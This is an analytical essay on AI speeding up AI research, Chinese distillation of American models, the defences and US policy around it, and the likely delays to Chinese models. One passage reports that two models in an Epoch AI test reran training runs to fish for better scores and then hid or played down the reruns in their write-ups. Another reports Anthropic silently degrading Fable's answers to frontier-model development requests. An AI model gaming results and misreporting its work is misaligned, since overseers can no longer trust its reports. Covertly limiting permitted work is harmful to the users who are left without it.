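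METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI help now accounts for about 80% of it, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. By that estimate, Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, and would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

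Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that rivals could gain a good deal from knowing how it works, even without seeing any answers from its models.

Doubling overall progress takes a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, and Cotra (2026) calculates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

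Suppose, as before, that a company's training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make each chip three times as productive, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. Doubling that pace means 144-fold growth a year (12 × 12). Chips still contribute a factor of four, so methods have to contribute a factor of 36 instead of three. Because growth compounds, this means methods must improve about 3.3 times as fast (ln 36 / ln 3). Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to between two and three because AI's share is uncertain.

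The second step separates labour from experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate at which researchers find better methods is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so working two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra's estimate for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the square relationship is an assumption and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

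### Why models still failed at inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published a month before METR's report, described an Epoch AI test with much less favorable results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI measured their work against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, published in a paper neither model had seen.

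On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its technique slowed training considerably, and at similar running times it achieved only 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper but still did not match its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

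The two findings are compatible because METR studied a company whose researchers use AI, while Owen and Bye studied AI working without researchers. A person who chooses the idea and catches false results can still save weeks by having a model write the code and do the routine runs. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Owen and Bye compared the models with only one human method, so their result is weak evidence about how the models would do on other research problems.

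For now, a strong model multiplies what a company's existing researchers and chips can produce, so it helps Anthropic and OpenAI more than a Chinese developer with fewer chips, even if all three have the same model.

A doubled pace would also widen the capability gap more than the usual lag figures show. Suppose a Chinese developer starts six months behind an American one and keeps improving at the old pace, while the American developer doubles its pace. After a year, the Chinese model matches what the American developer had nine months earlier, so the measured lag has grown by only three months. But the capability gap has tripled, from six months of progress at the old pace to eighteen.

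This case is pessimistic for China, because its developers also use AI tools and can learn from each better American release. Nobody seems to have measured their speed-up as METR measured Anthropic's. The lag in public models has not clearly grown, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included. If only public models are counted, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

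### Models held back from release

Mythos Preview is also the clearest case of a long delay between internal use and general sale. Anthropic's staff had it from February 24, 2026, and selected partners got it in April. Fable 5, the first model of its class on general sale according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, came out on June 9. For about 15 weeks, therefore, Anthropic's engineers could use a model of this strength while ordinary customers could not.

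The US government was involved in the next two cases. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 for "trusted partners" only, while an export-control directive kept Fable 5 off the market. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes those partners as approved by the government. For a few days at the end of June, ordinary customers could not buy either company's strongest model.

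A delay of this kind extends the lead in two ways. First, outsiders cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot query. Epoch AI listed this in April among the main limits on using distillation to keep up. Second, the developer can keep using the model for its own research. If a new internal model raises the pace of progress from 1.5 to 2 times the old rate, 15 weeks of exclusive use add seven and a half weeks of progress at the old rate. That gain is useful but modest compared with a lead of several months, unless the developer repeats it with every model.

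Selected partners can also gain a lot. Anthropic reported in May that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Holding a model back costs money, however. OpenAI says adoption provides the revenue, user feedback and knowledge of demand that let it invest in the next generation of models. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Tenfold annual growth is about 21% a month. If a delay cost Anthropic one month of growth, its revenue would be about a sixth lower than without the delay, and it could buy less compute. A developer that held back too much for too long would therefore lose some of its advantage in chips while trying to protect its advantage in models.

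Customers may also switch to other models, including Chinese open-weight ones, and the developer then loses their feedback. There seem to be no public figures for how many users or how much revenue developers lost because of the delays of 2026.

A developer can avoid part of the loss by keeping its best model private and selling a smaller one trained to imitate it. Customers still get much of the benefit, but a Chinese company that collects the outputs can copy only the smaller model. This would work less well for customers who need the largest model's knowledge, which smaller models tend to lack.

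### American tools in Chinese engineering

Chinese engineers use the released versions of the same tools, often by getting around Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-controlled companies. There is little direct evidence of how much they gain. Afra Wang's informal survey of a few dozen developers in early 2026 suggests that those developers preferred American coding tools, but it did not measure their work. Reports of Alibaba's ban on Claude software do not cover its effect on engineers' output.

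Evidence from elsewhere suggests that many programmers would hate to lose AI altogether. In a productivity study by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. But Chinese engineers who lose Claude can switch to Kimi, GLM or Qwen, so they lose only whatever advantage Claude has over those models.

That difference could be small for ordinary programming. An engineer who spends half the working day on code would work about 1.8 times as fast overall with a tool that makes coding eight times as fast, and 1.6 times as fast with one that makes it four times as fast. Switching from the first tool to the second would lower the engineer's output by 10%, while losing access to all such tools would lower it by 44%.

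The loss may be larger in research, because a weak model can waste experiments as well as time. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open AI systems, tested models including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 as research agents without internet access. It found striking differences in which experiments the models chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method. If models differ this much in research, a Chinese team cannot assume that one with a similar coding score will be equally useful for it.

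Switching also moves the computing onto Chinese companies' own chips, whereas queries to Claude run on hardware that Anthropic pays for. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so a single copy fills the memory of about 18 H100s. One copy can serve many engineers, but a developer that runs thousands of agents would have to take chips away from its experiments.

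Losing American tools would probably have done more harm in January 2026, when Wang met nobody using a Chinese one, than it would at the end of the year. The harm could grow again if American models improve as research assistants and Chinese ones don't keep up.

### Chinese models in American products

American developers build openly on Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported in July that prominent US developers were making products on top of them. In one well-documented case, the coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

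Other American developers train their models on the output of Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, pretrained its Inkling model independently but started its supervised fine-tuning with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, according to *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The makers of Olmo 3 did much the same with traces from Alibaba and DeepSeek models. Sequoia also cites a report that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned versions of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. That count appears to cover developers worldwide, so it doesn't measure how much American companies depend on Qwen.

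Chinese papers are useful even to American companies that would never build on a Chinese model. Epoch AI names DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and GRPO as examples of good research taste, and American developers can copy such methods. Published weights make this easier, since an engineer can run the model and check that a design works as described. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI or Anthropic has taken from Chinese research, because neither publishes the details of its models.

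These benefits could shrink. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are moving towards keeping their best models proprietary, and Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models. American companies could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, so their products would still work, but they would miss the next improvement. Similarly, a Chinese developer cut off from Claude keeps the answers it has stored but gets no new ones.

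Sequoia mainly objects to American terms of use, which bar a small American company from training on the outputs of GPT or Claude, though it may legally train on Kimi's. If Moonshot has learned from Claude, the American company can get some of Claude's ability only through a Chinese model. In Sequoia's view, this gives Chinese developers a recurring advantage over American makers of open models, who have to reproduce each new ability themselves or wait for a Chinese model they can learn from.

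The asymmetry is real, but its effect is uncertain. Sequoia itself credits Chinese developers with excellent researchers and strong pretrained models, and does not measure how much distillation adds. American open-model developers can already use Chinese models as teachers, and these were only about three months behind the best closed models in late 2026. Using Claude directly as a teacher would spare American developers that delay and reduce their dependence on China, but it would not give them a large base model to train.

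Sequoia proposes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell training rights to verified American and allied companies. The sellers could limit these rights to models older than their newest, exclude dangerous biological and cyber skills, and meter and audit use. If no such market develops, the government could make access a condition of major federal AI contracts. Sequoia invests in start-ups that would benefit, and the sellers would be helping to train cheaper competitors.

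The proposal also covers companies that publish their models' weights. A Chinese developer could download one of these models, train it further and use it as a teacher without opening an account with Anthropic. Delaying the rights by six months or a year would limit what the developer gained, but it would also make the rights less attractive to American companies that can already download a recent Kimi model.

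## How companies and the US government restrict access to model outputs

American AI companies can't stop customers from keeping the answers they buy, so they try to control who can buy them and to make the answers less useful for training other models. The US government has shared intelligence with the companies, given them advice and threatened sanctions, but most of the penalties under discussion were still proposals in early December 2026.

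### Requests and prompts

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) measures a distiller's resources by its query budget, the total number of requests it can send to the teacher model, and its data budget, the number of distinct prompts it has. Prices, usage limits and account closures restrict the query budget. The data budget depends mostly on the distiller's own work, because good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers.

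Usage limits can reduce a distiller's training examples by a smaller proportion than its requests, because some of the lost requests would have been repeat attempts at the same problems. Suppose a distiller has 10,000 hard problems and the teacher model has a 40% chance of solving each one on any attempt. With 40,000 requests, the distiller can try every problem four times and expect correct solutions to about 8,700. If usage limits leave it with 10,000 requests, it can try each problem only once and expect about 4,000 solutions. Cutting its requests by three quarters therefore cuts its training examples by a little over half.

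### Terms, bans and identity checks

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. The terms don't technically prevent distillation, but they give the companies grounds to close an account or sue. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the rule has gone largely unenforced, and that before the Chinese cases there was only one prominent example of a company's accounts being restricted. The rule mainly constrains customers who intend to obey it, such as American start-ups with investors and a reputation to protect. It has less effect on developers who use false accounts, since they have already decided to break the terms.

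Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The ban stops Chinese developers from opening a business account in their own name and pushes them towards resellers. NSA, CISA and FBI officials say the trade calls these resellers "transfer stations". Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The ban also shuts out people with no interest in distillation, such as programmers at a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore.

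Identity checks make false accounts harder to open. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most. Students, researchers and new companies now face more checks, although they often have the least paperwork to show. Checks can also be too slow to enforce a rule, which is why Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June.

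### Detecting unusual use

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models trained to sort requests, to find many similar prompts coming from coordinated accounts, a pattern that suggests distillation. The September advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise.

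When a company closes a distiller's account, the distiller can no longer use it to send requests. Detection also makes data harder to collect, because thousands of near-identical prompts are easy to spot and the distiller has to write more varied ones.

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* by 许. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators, accounts averaged about two exchanges every two hours. The accounts that Anthropic caught so quickly probably stood out because they were much busier.

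The usual complaint about systems that detect distillation is that they produce false positives. A hospital sorting 100,000 records sends many similar requests, as a developer distilling a model does, and Toner warned senators that many ways of restricting distillation would probably flag legitimate work too. Anthropic says the classifier it uses to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

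The share of flagged requests that come from distillers depends on how common distillers are. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of innocent requests and 99% of distillers' requests. If one request in 100 comes from a distiller, about 91% of the flagged requests come from distillers. If only one in 10,000 does, the share falls to 9%, and most of the people blocked have done nothing wrong. A company can reduce this harm by checking many requests from an account before banning it.

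Some account bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans for any reason and overturned about 1,700, or 3%. That could mean that errors are rare, or that innocent users struggle to prove their case. The count also excludes users who went to another company instead of appealing.

### Making the answers less useful

OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models' reasoning traces by showing customers only summaries. In an Anthropic test, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The summaries were therefore less useful for training. The second student still scored high, though some of its score may reflect what it could do before the training.

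Hiding a model's full reasoning also affects ordinary users. If a programmer's agent makes a strange change to the software, the programmer can read a summary of the agent's reasoning but not the step where it went wrong.

Anthropic's API returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form. Software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue its work. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API rejects the encrypted reasoning if the customer has changed the earlier part of the conversation. This restriction applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 when they use four recent Claude models. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning or a linked account can reuse it.

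Developers had legitimate reasons to edit conversations, such as shortening a long one to save money or giving an agent different tools halfway through a task. They now have to rewrite programs that do this or let the API discard the reasoning, which can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

Anthropic also lowers usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. Since September 24, it has charged for the requests it blocks, including those its classifier flags by mistake.

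A company can also give a suspected distiller slightly worse answers, as the September advisory recommends. The distiller then can't be confident in its own data, because bad examples that look good may end up in the training set. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would also get worse answers and have no way to know. The agencies suggest telling legitimate researchers about the changes, but this helps only those the company has recognised as legitimate.

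*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards for cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic also wrote in the model's documentation that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models, without telling the user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that after an outcry from customers in June, the company admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It then made the restriction visible, so that flagged requests go openly to the older Opus 4.8. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this kind of refusal altogether. One drawback of a visible restriction is that a distiller also learns at once that the company has flagged its request.

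Libon and colleagues found that altering a model's outputs to hinder distillation can seem to work against a simple distiller but be much less effective against a slightly more capable one.

The most restrictive option is to sell a model only inside the company's own products, such as a chat app or a programming agent, and offer no API. The company then controls the software that sends requests as well as the software that answers them, so a distiller can no longer easily automate requests or choose the model's settings. Some restrictions are also less trouble for customers inside such products. For example, Claude Code users don't have to change anything for preserved thinking.

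But this wouldn't stop distillation completely. The American agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk, and that MiniMax drew training material from Claude Code. It would also badly hurt other customers, because no business could build the model into its own software. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview early to selected partners, they had more freedom and unknown customers were kept out, but most businesses had no access.

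### Why raising the cost can be enough

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The figure covers reasoning tokens, according to *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, so it doesn't show that distillers collected fewer final answers. It also excludes any extraction Anthropic fails to detect. Still, even a 90% reduction would be a serious problem for a distiller.

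One reason is that newer models would make most of the answers obsolete long before a slower campaign finished collecting them. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators lasted 45 days. At a tenth of that pace, collecting the same answers would take about 15 months, and at a hundredth, more than 12 years.

Defences can also make distillation more expensive. Ten billion output tokens from Fable 5 cost $500,000 at the list price. If a distiller had to pay for every attempt, the same amount of usable text would cost $5 million if one attempt in ten worked, and $50 million if one in a hundred did. A large company could pay either sum, but as the cost rose it would have more reason to hire experts or generate the examples with its own models. A defence can be worthwhile if it makes distillation more expensive than those alternatives, even if a determined distiller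 can still get past it.

The distiller could also go to another American company, so Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences. It admits that they have a commercial incentive not to. A competitor that doesn't block distillers can keep the income from them. Anthropic says it has turned down trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At Opus 4.8's list prices, each trillion tokens would bring in $5 million to $25 million, depending on how many of them Claude generated.

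### Sharing information

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023 to work on safety. According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation through the Forum. Sharing can help because a developer that divides its requests among three companies may look like a modest customer to each of them, and they can see the whole campaign only by comparing records.

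The companies have limited what they share because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that sharing narrow technical information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, is probably already lawful. But cautious company lawyers want clearer guidance. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014. Congress could also pass a law that explicitly protects this sharing.

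In a White House memo of April 23, 2026, known as NSTM-4, Kratsios told the heads of federal agencies that the administration would share intelligence on distillation campaigns with American companies and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He also promised to make it easier for companies to coordinate and to "explore a range of measures" against the foreign actors responsible. The memo imposed no penalties. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments and sent a formal message to Beijing.

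The agencies' September advisory added technical detail and recommended three voluntary measures: detecting distillation campaigns, altering answers, and comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to several models. The third is probably the least controversial, because it can expose a campaign without making anyone's answers worse.

### Sanctions and bills in Congress

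In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened stronger measures, Axios reported. He wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. Companies need a licence to export American goods or technology to the foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the list over distillation. Zhou also reports that David Sacks, who is influential in Trump's AI policy, suggested that if companies defended their models better, the government might have less need to act. OpenAI's Brockman has similarly called distillation "definitely a technical issue".

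Just Security disagrees, arguing that private defences can't change the incentives of Chinese developers, who gain a lot from distillation and risk very little. This argument was strong in the spring, but it is somewhat weaker if Anthropic's October figures are right, because failed attempts would now cost money too.

Adding a company to the Entity List doesn't necessarily stop it from distilling. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party notes that Zhipu, or Z.ai, is already on the list. The Commerce Department added it in January 2025, and the September advisory says that Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A company that gets access through false accounts has no reason to apply for a licence. A listing may work better against intermediaries, because American cloud platforms and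 resellers would have to screen their customers more carefully.

Full sanctions would go further, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to do business with it. Sanctions would complicate payments, hosting and licences for American firms that have built products on the company's open-weight models.

Congress is considering several measures that bear on distillation or on the models that may result from it:

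| Proposal | Main effect | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | A public list of companies that extract capabilities from American models, with possible sanctions | Through the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April; not passed by mid-November |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | No federal use or purchase of Chinese models, or of software built on them | Introduced on October 1 |
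| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | No Defense Department use of models from at least ten Chinese companies, or of models derived from them | Part of the Senate's proposal in October |

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act deals with distillation most directly. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible for distillation and the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. Officials would then vote on whether to put each company or network on the Entity List. The president could impose sanctions but would not have to. Just Security considers this discretion an advantage because it lets the president use the threat of sanctions in bargaining.

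The bill would also require findings on how the developers use distillation. Just Security supports sanctions but concedes that public evidence does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer. Congress would therefore create the penalties before it had the evidence needed to judge how much they matter, though the officials applying them would have that evidence from the findings.

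On November 15, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, arguing that it would give American companies more time to develop AI safely. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. But the three measures that congressional leaders had agreed to add by early December all concern chip exports, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). In August, two senators had also introduced four bills on export controls, China's AI capabilities and espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

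### Whether distillation is illegal

No US law forbids training one model on the outputs of another. A customer that does so against the terms of use has broken a contract, which is how Toner describes the distillation campaigns. The model provider can close the account and claim damages, but the party that accepted the terms may be a reseller or someone using a fake identity, and an American court's judgment is hard to enforce against a company in China.

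Officials who call distillation theft need a stronger legal basis, and trade-secret law may provide one. It counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret but allows people to reverse engineer a product they have bought. Toner suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The case would be strongest if the developer had used false identities to extract reasoning that the competitor hides, and much weaker if it had collected only ordinary answers, which the competitor sells to anyone who meets its conditions.

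Copyright looks like a less promising way to stop distillation. American law protects works by human authors, so text written entirely by a model generally has no copyright. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights the companies hold in their models' answers. Fudan University says there is still no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property.

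In June 2025, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, a California court held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but it let the claims over pirated copies go ahead. By rough analogy, a court might accept training on a model's answers and still object to how a developer got them. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, similarly thinks the wrongdoing lies in using false identities and extracting information the company did not mean to reveal. He would call this "jailbreaking or abuse" to avoid discrediting distillation in general.

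### Objections

Lambert fears that a crackdown would hurt American researchers and small companies more than Chinese developers. Academics routinely distill models for research, and most start-ups with limited resources have probably distilled models too. They would stop if the legal risk became too high, while Chinese companies might well continue. He worries most about a rule that would make it risky to use Chinese open-weight models. There is no immediate American substitute, and he expects that building one and getting people to adopt it would take more than six months.

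The administration replies that it objects only to covert, industrial-scale distillation. Kratsios has said that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation, and the Model Theft Act is aimed at foreign attackers. That answers the objection for most academic work, but not every proposal in Congress is so limited. The Senate's defence provision covers models "substantially derived" from restricted companies' models, including through distillation. Alibaba is one of those companies, and its model supplied most of Olmo 3's mathematics and code traces. The provision could therefore keep the Defense Department from using Olmo 3, one of the most open American models. Olmo would remain legal, but developers who hope for government customers would have good reason to avoid distilling from Chinese models.

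Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. When Anthropic complained about distillation in February, Elon Musk accused it of stealing from human programmers. When a lawyer in Musk's court case against OpenAI asked whether his own company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." The September advisory, however, names only Chinese companies.

The companies can fairly reply that their own past conduct doesn't entitle anyone to open thousands of false accounts. Anthropic also agreed to pay for its use of pirated books, but it has reported no payment from the developers it accuses beyond their API bills. The government's defence is that it cares about China's military and economic power and has less reason to worry about xAI. This is a coherent security reason for treating Chinese companies differently, but it doesn't explain why the same use of another company's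 answers should count as theft in China and as ordinary business in the United States.

Toner warns that companies that focus too narrowly on distillation may neglect to protect their parameter files. She therefore prefers measures, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse, that also help against other threats. By that standard, sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum is better than altering answers, because companies can use the same channels to warn each other about hackers and fraudsters.

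## Whether the restrictions slow Chinese progress

The most direct evidence comes from a Reuters report of November 26, 2026, carried by The Business Times. According to anonymous sources, Z.ai had missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Anonymous sources also said that Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all the computing power it rents abroad.

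### The delays of late 2026

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, designed with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but later moved its target to the end of the year. Two people told Reuters that the company was behind schedule, but only one of them attributed part of the delay to safeguards against distillation. That person also said the new American rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. By this account, better safeguards explain part of a delay of about a month, and the chip rule could add another one to three months or more.

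The chip rule can hardly explain the missed November date, because it took effect only on November 19 and gives existing data centres until February 17 to get a licence. Ordinary training problems could explain some of the delay, since GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a first training run at a new size can easily take longer than planned.

Still, better safeguards could delay a model. The American agencies say Z.ai had collected reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Developers use such traces mainly after pretraining, so without them a developer could finish the most expensive stage on time but lack enough good examples for fine-tuning. It would then have to look for another source or release a weaker model than planned.

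Moonshot's forecast is about chips. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says that Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, and that losing all of this computing power would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company planned to make K4 significantly larger than K3 and was looking for more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Training a larger model on fewer chips would take longer even if Moonshot could query Claude freely.

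Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At the rental price of late October, that sum would rent about 2,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with roughly the computing power of 5,000 H100s, for a year. Moonshot may make up some of the loss, as it is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has some protection because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

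Tencent is a useful comparison because the September advisory on distillation does not name it. In November, the company said its next model would be late and development would slow. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed American chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tencent may also have used outputs from American models, but its delay suggests that a shortage of chips can hold up a model even if safeguards against distillation do not improve.

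Chinese developers nevertheless kept releasing better models that autumn. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, about two months after the first closed model to reach the same score. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23, three days before the Reuters report. These releases suggest that the restrictions had not halted progress, but they are weak evidence of what happens next. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro less than four months after announcing K3, so both companies could have relied largely on answers they had collected before Anthropic reported the first results of its new defences in October.

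### A simple model of the delay

A rough calculation can show how many months the loss of distillation might cost. What follows is an illustration, and its inputs are guesses. In the earlier formula, an American developer with R times as much compute as a Chinese one leads by ln R / ln g years if effective compute grows g-fold a year on both sides. If distillation lets the Chinese developer reach a given result with k times less compute, the effective gap shrinks to R/k. Losing distillation therefore adds

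added lag in years = ln k / ln g

With k = 3 and g = 12, the added lag is 0.44 years, or about five months. For a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute, the total lag would rise from about six months to about eleven.

The least certain part may be g. Its value of 12 is the round number assumed earlier. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and if the whole frontier had accelerated as much, g would be 144.

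| Compute saved by distillation (k) | Added lag at g = 6 | At g = 12 | At g = 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.7 months | 2.0 months | 1.0 month |
| 2 times | 4.6 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 3 times | 7.4 months | 5.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 6 times | 12 months | 8.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 10 times | 15.4 months | 11.1 months | 5.6 months |

METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. At k = 3, those speed-ups give added lags of 4.1 and 1.8 months, respectively.

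Epoch AI guessed that the saving is several-fold, so the rows for two and three times are the most plausible, and six times is a high estimate.

Faster progress makes the loss smaller because a developer that needs three times as much compute has to wait until its effective compute has tripled, which takes less time when growth is faster. But the right-hand column applies only if Chinese developers accelerate as well. If effective compute grew 144-fold a year at the American frontier and only twelvefold in China, the lag would eventually grow by six months every year, and distillation would matter little by comparison.

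The News International reports, without giving a source, that researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely, an increase of three to six months. At g = 12, this implies that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5, close to Epoch AI's guess. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives a figure of up to nine months but blames chip controls as well as the crackdown on distillation, so it is unclear how much of the increase each would cause.

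### A single delay or a lasting slowdown

In this model, losing distillation lengthens the lag once. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind when its access ends. It now needs three times as much compute for any given result, so its progress stalls for about five months while its chips and methods improve. After that, it advances at the old rate and stays about eleven months behind.

A lasting limit on chips works differently because it slows the growth of Chinese compute. If Chinese compute grows threefold a year while American compute grows fourfold, and methods improve equally fast on both sides, the lag grows by 1.4 months every year. If Chinese compute only doubles each year, the lag grows by 3.3 months a year, and after about 19 months the chip limit has added more to the lag than the loss of distillation has. This is a strong reason to expect chip limits to matter more in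 the long run, even if better safeguards slow Chinese developers more in the first year.

The model leaves out several things that could change this result. One is that distillation saves much more compute for some skills than for others. DeepSeek's small models needed far less compute to learn competition mathematics from R1 than to learn science. A cut-off might now barely slow Chinese developers in mathematics, where they have many good models to distill from, but slow them much more in long programming tasks, where they have few.

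The value of k also depends on how far ahead the teacher is, because a much better model can demonstrate whole skills that the student lacks, while a slightly better one has little to offer. If chip limits push Chinese developers further behind, American models' outputs will become more useful to them. But Anthropic points out that effective distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip limits could also make distillation less useful. Because the restrictions on chips and model access affect each other, adding up their separate effects could give the wrong total.

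A cut-off could also slow growth permanently if developers need strong models to do research. METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A Chinese developer whose own model is five months worse would get less help from it, find better methods more slowly and fall further behind. Losing American coding tools would have a similar effect.

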